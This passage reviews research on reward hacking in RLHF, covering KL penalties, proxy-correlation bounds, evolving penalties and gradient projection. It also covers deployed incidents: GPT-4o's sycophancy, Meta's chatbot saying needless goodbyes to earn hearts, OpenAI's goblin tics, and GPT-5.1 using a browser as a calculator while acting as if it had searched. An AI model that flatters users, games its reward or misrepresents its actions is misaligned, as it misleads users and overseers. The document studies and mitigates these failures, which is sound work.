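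Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty and found that the gold score at a given divergence did not depend on the coefficient. A stronger penalty only made the policy converge sooner, much like stopping training early. The penalised runs reached a higher proxy score at the same divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores, so the researchers left the penalty out of all their other experiments.

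This result fits the honest-exploit example, where lowering the KL coefficient also moved the best policy along a single curve. Choosing a coefficient or a stopping time selects a point on such a curve, and either choice needs an outside measure of quality. Gao and colleagues warn that their finding may depend on the training settings. They used PPO, which already restrains each update, and noted that this implicit restraint seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty.

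Later work has confirmed the rise and fall more firmly than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure, but that a quadratic curve in d fits about equally well. Correcting for reply length did not relieve overoptimisation in that study and may have worsened it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of preference data. A developer would need such a law to decide how many more ratings to buy.

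A divergence that is safe for one method also may not be safe for another. Best-of-n sampling draws n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which gives a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n. Picking the best of 1,000 replies therefore gives a divergence of only about 5.9 nats. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning diverged far more before reaching the same gold score, though its gold score eventually reached a higher peak.

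### Matching the constraint to the reward's errors

A KL penalty does not depend on how accurate the reward is. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan consider proxies that have a correlation r with the true reward over the reference policy's behaviour. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting less true reward than the reference policy did.

If both rewards are in units of their standard deviations under the reference policy, the proxy splits into r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an unrelated error. A policy with a chi-squared divergence of χ² from the reference can raise the average of that error by at most √χ². This gives their lower bound:

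gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r

Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy reward rises by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25 standard deviations, so the true reward may fall.

The proxy gain can't exceed √χ², so the bound guarantees an improvement only if the policy achieves at least √(1 − r²) of the largest proxy gain its divergence allows. That share is 60% when r is 0.8 and 87% when r is 0.5. The judges that Gandhi and colleagues checked before training had correlations described only as above 0.5, so those checks left plenty of room for exploitation.

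For tasks with several steps, the divergence compares how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there. In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation, the hacked policy stops cars on the on-ramps indefinitely, which human drivers hardly ever do. In a conversation, the same measure would include how often the two policies reach each conversation history, which depends partly on their earlier replies.

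*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, gives the strength of the constraint as the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). The constraint is therefore zero for a perfect proxy and gets stronger as r falls toward zero. To set the constraint, a developer has to estimate r from trustworthy ratings of a sample of the reference policy's replies.

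*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the reward model's training data to constrain replies. The method first fits a next-token distribution to that data. A token counts as supported if the distribution gives it a probability above zero at that point in the reply. During reinforcement learning, the method computes the expected future reward of supported tokens as usual and assigns every unsupported token the lowest possible value.

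Suppose a supported token has an estimated value of 1.5, an unsupported one has 4, and the minimum is −5. Ordinary training would favour the unsupported token, but the new rule makes it the worst choice. Dai and colleagues prove that training under this rule converges to the best policy that uses only supported tokens.

Dai and colleagues also tested whether the reward model is more accurate on supported replies. The proxy agreed with a gold reward model on 75.91% of comparisons involving supported replies and 58.10% of those involving unsupported ones, and ordinary training produced more unsupported replies over time. They report that their method prevented overoptimisation better than the alternatives they tried. It adds little computation because one model predicts both the reward and the next-token distribution.

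The method can't catch exploits made of familiar words. Counselling data surely contain replies that open with "Okay" or ask two questions, so every token of such a reply could be supported. Even among supported comparisons, the proxy misjudged about a quarter. A language model's output layer also never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so a working system needs a cut-off, which determines how much unusual wording the policy may use.

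### Adding penalties as exploits appear

Baldo and colleagues target particular habits. Their method, Dynalize, changes the reward during training while leaving the reward model as it is:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of active penalties the reply triggers

Every five training steps, the large language model GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent replies, two for each of 16 prompts, along with their scores. Labels mark which replies scored above their group's average, because training reinforces those. GLM 5.2 looks for flaws that the reward model seems to reward and describes each in terms a judge can check on a single reply. A proposed penalty needs evidence from at least two prompts, and a second pass discards proposals that overlap with existing penalties.

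At most one new penalty enters the active list at a time. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then checks every training reply against the whole list in one pass. A penalty leaves the list when no sampled reply triggers it, but it can return later. In the story-writing run, a penalty for excessive length entered the list at step 25 and again at step 45.

The counselling penalties were added in roughly the order that the habits became noticeable. The first, at step 5, was for telling users what they had achieved or realised before they said so themselves. Penalties followed for stacking several questions in one reply at step 37, for conversational filler at step 47, and for offering two options to choose from at step 97. "Okay" openings spread just as they had without penalties, then declined once a penalty explicitly covered them. Stacked questions and filler never disappeared entirely, so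 their penalties stayed active to the end.

With evolving penalties, the policy's MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and finished at 3.80, while the policy trained on the reward model alone peaked at 3.69 and finished at 3.37. The largest difference was in natural, non-formulaic language, where the penalised policy averaged 3.66 late in training and the other policy averaged 2.52. By the end, replies to held-out prompts triggered fewer than two of the twenty penalties on average, compared with more than four when the policy was trained without penalties. In story writing, the final benchmark score was 60.5 out of 100 with penalties and 54.8 without.

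These gains came with a slightly lower reward model score in counselling, where the average late in training was 0.92 with penalties and 1.00 without. The gap was larger in story writing, where the average was 10.93 with penalties and 12.19 without. The training loss included a KL regulariser in both conditions, so the exploitation occurred despite some KL regularisation. Baldo and colleagues did not compare their method with a range of KL coefficients.

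In the ice-cream conversation, the penalised policy no longer invented a first date. It asked, "Was it a special place, or just a spontaneous thing". This reply is shorter and more relevant, but it still offers the user two options.

In the multi-turn run, the judge checked each of the policy's replies. With penalties, the MindEval score stayed high instead of rising and then falling. The thirteen penalties from this run again included ones for stacked questions and questions with built-in options, as well as for ritual closings, such as asking whether there was anything else to go over.

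Under the multi-turn rule, however, a conversation loses 0.5 only once for each penalty it triggers, no matter how many replies trigger it. A policy that stacks questions in its first reply can therefore do so in the next three without a further penalty. Applying the penalty to each occurrence would remove that incentive.

Evolving penalties also produced a better policy when Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on the exploits they had found. Some of the new exploits were the opposite of the old ones. The original reward model had encouraged long explanations, and the retrained one also rewarded abrupt sign-offs such as "Night." A fixed list of penalties from the first run would not have covered these sign-offs.

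The timing of a penalty matters because a penalty has no effect on a pattern that every reply in a GRPO group shares. If 60% of replies open with "Okay", the chance that all replies in a group of sixteen do so is about 0.03%, but if 99% do, it is about 85%. Preserving some policy entropy could therefore help penalties work.

The method can't counter an exploit until it appears in the text, and its judge must read every reply, which makes training more expensive. GLM 5.2 runs in the background, so its size does not slow training.

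### Restricting the direction of updates

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restrict how the model's parameters can change, rather than constraining its replies or modifying the reward. They noticed that the main direction of parameter change stayed fairly steady in normal training but turned sharply in runs that exploited the reward. Between steps 20 and 80, the average similarity of these directions was around 0.8 in a normal run and roughly 0.2 lower in a hacking run.

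Their method begins with brief supervised training on clean data. The researchers then use singular value decomposition to split the change in each weight matrix into directions ranked by size, and keep the top K as trusted directions. During reinforcement learning, they project every gradient onto those directions, giving more weight to the larger ones, and discard the rest of the gradient. If a gradient is (3, 4) and the only trusted direction is the first axis, the update uses (3, 0).

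They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems whose prompts contained a loophole. The true reward comes from problems without the loophole. The table also includes a method that penalises large gradients and another that seeks solutions where small parameter changes have little effect.

| Method | Best true reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
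| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Flatter solutions | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

All runs used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, which evidently did not prevent exploitation. Ordinary training reached a proxy reward of nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps. With one trusted direction, the policy did not reach that level in 400 steps. With five or ten trusted directions, it showed no hacking until about step 200.

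The projection also makes gradients smaller, so slower learning might explain part of the delay. A control run with a lower learning rate and no projection would help separate the two effects. Deng and colleagues call the study preliminary, and it covers one model and one planted loophole. In dialogue, the clean data would have to be good conversations, and any stock phrases in them would help define the trusted directions.

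### Lowering the score of unfamiliar replies

Some methods leave the model unchanged and affect only which reply is selected. Best-of-N sampling suffers from the winner's curse, in which the highest-scoring candidate is often one that the reward model has overestimated. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) correct for this in *From Curiosity to Caution* by subtracting an uncertainty estimate from each score.

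They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for typical replies. The network predicts poorly on replies unlike those it has seen, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity:

adjusted score = reward model's score − λ × prediction error

They generated replies with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and trained the network only on replies to the school maths problems in GSM8K. The other two test sets contain harder maths and a mixture of reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and with 512 candidates.

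| Selection by | GSM8K, best | 512 | MATH-500, best | 512 | BigBench-Hard, best | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Familiarity only | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, combining the two scores worked best. On the harder sets, the reward model was so unreliable that ignoring it gave better answers. Subtracting uncertainty helped on those sets too, but it didn't fully make up for the reward model's bad scores.

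Familiarity may have helped partly by favouring replies in the required format. In one example, the reward model's top choice was a long, wrong solution that did not follow the required answer format, while the adjusted score favoured short solutions that did. Scoring each reply adds a modest amount of computation, about as much as running the reward model.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) limit how strongly selection relies on the proxy score. Their soft version of best-of-n picks each reply with a probability proportional to exp(λ × score). They prove that, under certain conditions on the selection method, the average true reward either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or has a single turning point. If that turning point is a peak, the best λ is the value at which proxy scores and true rewards are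 no longer positively correlated among the selected replies.

In a synthetic test where the proxy was wrong only for the top 5% of replies, tuning λ raised the average true reward by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n once there were roughly 50 candidates. When a proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the best λ was zero, which picks a reply at random. Tuning λ requires true-reward scores for a calibration sample, so it depends on outside ratings, as does choosing a KL coefficient or a stopping point.

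### How the studies measure reward fidelity

Reward fidelity is how closely the reward, including any regulariser, matches the intended objective in ranking replies. Only some of these studies measure ranking. Dai and colleagues count correct comparisons, Baldo and colleagues report their reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, and Laidlaw and colleagues use a correlation. All three measure the reward before the remedy changes it.

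Dai and colleagues found that reward model accuracy drops on unfamiliar replies, so accuracy measured before training may not hold later. A more direct test would ask people to rank pairs of replies from the current policy, then compare those rankings with both the original and the adjusted reward. Repeating the test during training would show whether a remedy keeps the reward consistent with people's rankings as the policy changes.

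The other studies judge the reward by the policy or replies it produces. Maths answers can be checked almost exactly because they are either right or wrong. A gold reward model is cheap and consistent, but Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want. Jaques and colleagues' ratings are the closest to the intended objective because they came from people who had talked to the bots, though the bots were primitive by current standards.

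MindEval falls between these. GLM 5.2 proposed the penalties, played the patient and judged the conversations, so its scores might have favoured the policy that avoided the flaws it had identified. Baldo and colleagues therefore had two other models rescore the same conversations. Late in training, the penalised policy led by 0.45 points when GLM 5.2 was the judge, and by 0.46 and 0.64 points with the other two. This largely rules out a bias specific to GLM 5.2 as a judge, but the patient was still simulated. Human ratings would have problems too. Baldo and colleagues cite evidence that psychiatrists agree poorly when they rate model replies, even with a shared scoring guide.

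### When a constraint also blocks improvement

A remedy that only stops training early can at best match the unconstrained policy's peak. Comparing a remedy's final result with that peak therefore shows whether the remedy did more than stop training early. The comparison slightly favours the unconstrained policy, because its peak is chosen with hindsight.

| Remedy and what it constrains | Test | Unconstrained method's fall from its peak | Remedy's final score relative to that peak |
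|---|---|---|---|
| Evolving penalties (reward) | Counselling, 1–6 | 0.32 | +0.11 |
| Evolving penalties (reward) | Stories, 0–100 | 4.1 | +1.6 |
| Five trusted directions (updates) | Maths with a loophole, true reward | 0.505 | +0.024 |
| Reward minus uncertainty (selection) | GSM8K, % correct | 7.8 | +1.8 |
| Reward minus uncertainty (selection) | MATH-500, % correct | 3.0 | −1.4 |
| Reward minus uncertainty (selection) | BigBench-Hard, % correct | 15.6 | −6.3 |

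Each remedy prevented much of the decline, but the gains beyond the peak were small. On the last two tests, a well-chosen N would have done better than the combined score with 512 candidates. Yu and colleagues similarly criticize an earlier selection method based on chi-squared divergence. That method kept accuracy from falling as N grew, but it seldom beat ordinary best-of-N with a well-tuned N, because it held back good unusual replies along with bad ones.

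The other constraints can also block improvement. Deng and colleagues suppressed the loophole for longest when they used a single trusted direction, but this also gave the model the least room to learn. Dai and colleagues' rule excludes any wording absent from the reward model's data, including wording that people would have preferred.

Specific penalties are less restrictive, but they can be wrong or count the same fault more than once. Despite the check for overlap, at least five of the twenty counselling penalties concern explaining why a symptom matters or why an exercise works. If three were active together, one such explanation could lower a reply's score by 1.5 points. Most of these penalties cover only explanations the user did not ask for, but a counsellor sometimes has good reason to offer one.

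In counselling, favouring familiar replies could have the same drawback as rewarding low entropy, because a stock phrase such as "Okay, tell me more" is more typical than a specific question about a client's dentist appointment.

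## Reward exploitation observed in deployed chatbots

Deployed chatbots have developed some of the same problems as the models in these experiments, including excessive agreement and stock phrases. Most of the evidence comes from the developers, because outsiders can't see the rewards or the training runs. In this section, "entropy" means policy entropy.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

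OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted mix of rewards for replies that are, for example, correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

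For example, suppose the primary reward scores an honest reply 0.3 points above a flattering one. If the thumbs reward favours the flattering reply by 0.2, the honest reply still leads by 0.1, but a second change that also favours flattery by 0.2 would put the flattering reply ahead by 0.1. Testing either change alone would not reveal the problem. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, although it also evaluates the combined model.

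An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Users can rate a reply as soon as they read it, before they know whether its advice is good. A reward based on these ratings can therefore favour replies that please users now but cause problems later, as happened in laboratory experiments with simulated users.

### Why the tests passed it

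The update went through OpenAI's usual release process. Offline tests of areas such as maths, coding and personality generally looked good, but none of the tests used for release decisions specifically tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users rather than responses to people looking for reassurance.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives different versions of a model to different users and compares the results. The small group who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, and usage patterns. Because the update had also been trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the test was not an independent check. A policy that had learned to win approval by flattery would likely do well on it.

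The only warning came from expert testers who talked to the model. Some said it felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the instructions the model reads before a conversation, and then restored the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback reversed all the update's changes at once, so it doesn't show how much the thumbs reward contributed. OpenAI could have tested this by training the same update without that reward, but it reports no such run. OpenAI's explanation is an informed judgement by people with access to the data, which is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

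OpenAI then committed to treating problems such as deception and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good, and began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also planned to give more weight to expert testing and to let some users volunteer to try models early. It said it would revise how it uses feedback in training to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction is closer to the intended objective than an immediate rating, but it is still a proxy, and a policy might raise it by making users dependent.

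### Needless goodbyes at Meta

Meta's paper *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a live experiment with a control group. The researchers trained versions of the Meta AI chatbot to attract Love reactions, heart emojis that users can attach to a reply. Only about one reply in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would receive a heart, then combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety.

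The experiment compared three policies that differed only in the weight on the Love reward. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. Each policy answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on the Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | – | – | 0.72% |
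| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The policy learned to say goodbye even when the user wasn't leaving. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it answered, "It was nice chatting with you." In another, the user typed gibberish and the policy with the highest Love weight kept saying goodbye. Both policies trained on the Love reward also ended about half as many replies with a follow-up question.

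The reward model predicted Love reactions (hearts) well. Across ten earlier chatbots, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from users, and in the experiment, users gave more hearts to the policies it scored highly. Much of the problem was therefore that hearts are an imperfect sign of a good reply. A preference model that overrates "Okay" has a different fault, because it misjudges what people prefer.

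The goodbyes explain little of the rise in hearts. Per million replies, the policy with the highest Love weight produced about 20,800 more goodbyes than the control and received about 280 more hearts. If a goodbye doubles the usual one-in-a-thousand chance of a heart, the extra goodbyes account for about 21 of the 280. Han and colleagues think the main change was a more cheerful tone, which is harder to count and to classify as exploitation.

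Han and colleagues claim in their introduction that training maintained helpfulness and safety, but the helpfulness score fell by 16% at the highest Love weight. Adding the Love reward had cut helpfulness's share of the total weight from 70% to 54%, the same kind of dilution that OpenAI described. Each reward also had its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness reward never scored replies to the Love prompts and could not penalise a needless goodbye there. Han and colleagues suggest counting the Love reward only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness. In their experiment, they limited the exploitation by trying different weights.

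Han and colleagues saw no visible reward hacking at a weight of 0.1, because the policy did not repeat its goodbyes, but the share of replies containing "bye" had still almost tripled. The 9.7% gain in hearts at that weight is also less certain than it looks. It was only just significant (p = 0.034), and they calculated significance as if every prompt were independent, even though they randomized by user and one user can send many prompts. The 28% gain is too large for this to matter much.

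### Goblins

OpenAI's later models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors, a habit that OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces to a reward for personality. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI was not especially alarmed at the time, but a larger increase with GPT-5.4 prompted an investigation.

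The first clue was that mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose and whose system prompt asked for playful language. This personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then compared replies to the same training tasks with and without creature words. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the replies with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Because the replies were to the same tasks, the result can't be explained by some tasks being more likely to produce both goblins and high scores, so the evidence against the reward is stronger than in the GPT-4o incident. OpenAI does not report how large the difference in score was, but as with "Okay", a small difference could have been enough to produce the habit.

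The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but creature words increased during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, mentions might double from 2% to 4% of replies with the prompt and from 0.02% to 0.04% without it. Most mentions would still occur under the Nerdy personality, but they would also become more common in other conversations.

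OpenAI says that training transferred the style from one setting to the other. A second reward that also favoured creatures could produce the same pattern, and only a training run without the Nerdy reward would clearly separate the two explanations.

The habit could also pass from one model to the next because OpenAI reuses some model-written replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate them. A search of this data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further investigation found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

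Removing a reward doesn't remove a habit that a model has already learned. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress these mentions.

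### Searching for new habits before release

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested a way to find such problems before a model is released. They took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders then checked for misbehaviour. Because the method uses ordinary conversations, it can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for.

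GPT-5.1 used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. This behavior, called "calculator hacking", has been classified as a form of reward hacking. In a retrospective test, one detection method would have found it before release.

The method's forecasts of how often a known problem would occur were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, it predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a more accurate forecast. Cases of emotional reliance, which OpenAI had also raised as a concern about the GPT-4o update, rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000, although the method had predicted a fall to 10.6.

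The method did better at predicting the direction of large changes. It was right for 12 of the 13 categories of disallowed content whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's existing tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, were right for 7. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and live systems, such as how tools behave.

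A sample of 100,000 replies from Meta's most heavily optimised policy would contain about 2,800 "bye" messages, so a habit like that would be common enough to detect. But each grader judges one reply at a time, so to notice it, the developer would also have to compare how often the old and new models use the same words.

### KL penalties and entropy in production training

OpenAI's accounts of the flattery and the goblins don't include a KL coefficient or an entropy setting. Some developers publish the form of their training objective, including the KL penalty, as DeepSeek did for V3. But to judge a remedy, a reader needs both the setting and a measurement of the exploit in the same model, preferably with a second run at a different setting.

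In Meta's experiment, Han and colleagues used a KL penalty, but the needless goodbyes appeared anyway. The three policies differed only in the Love reward, so comparing them with the control group isolates its effect. Because nothing else varied, the experiment can't show whether a stronger KL penalty or an entropy bonus would have helped. A fourth policy with the same Love weight and a larger KL coefficient would have tested the stronger penalty.

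A rough calculation suggests that the KL penalty for the extra goodbyes would be very small. Suppose the reference policy said "bye" as often as the control, in 0.72% of replies. An increase to 2.8% would add about 0.017 nats of divergence, counting only whether a reply contains the word. With a coefficient of 0.05, the value used in the summarisation experiments, this would lower the average reward by less than 0.001. The more cheerful tone would add further divergence.

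An entropy bonus could even encourage the habit at first, because whether a reply contains a rare word becomes less predictable as the word becomes more common. Here, the entropy of the choice between using the word and leaving it out rises from about 0.04 to 0.13 nats, and it would keep rising until half of all replies contained the word. Total policy entropy could still fall if the rest of each reply became more uniform, but a floor on total entropy would not reliably detect a habit at this stage.

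GPT-5.5's supervised data contained mentions of goblins. If OpenAI used the model trained on that data as the reference policy, a KL penalty would have made later training slightly less likely to remove goblins from the model's responses.
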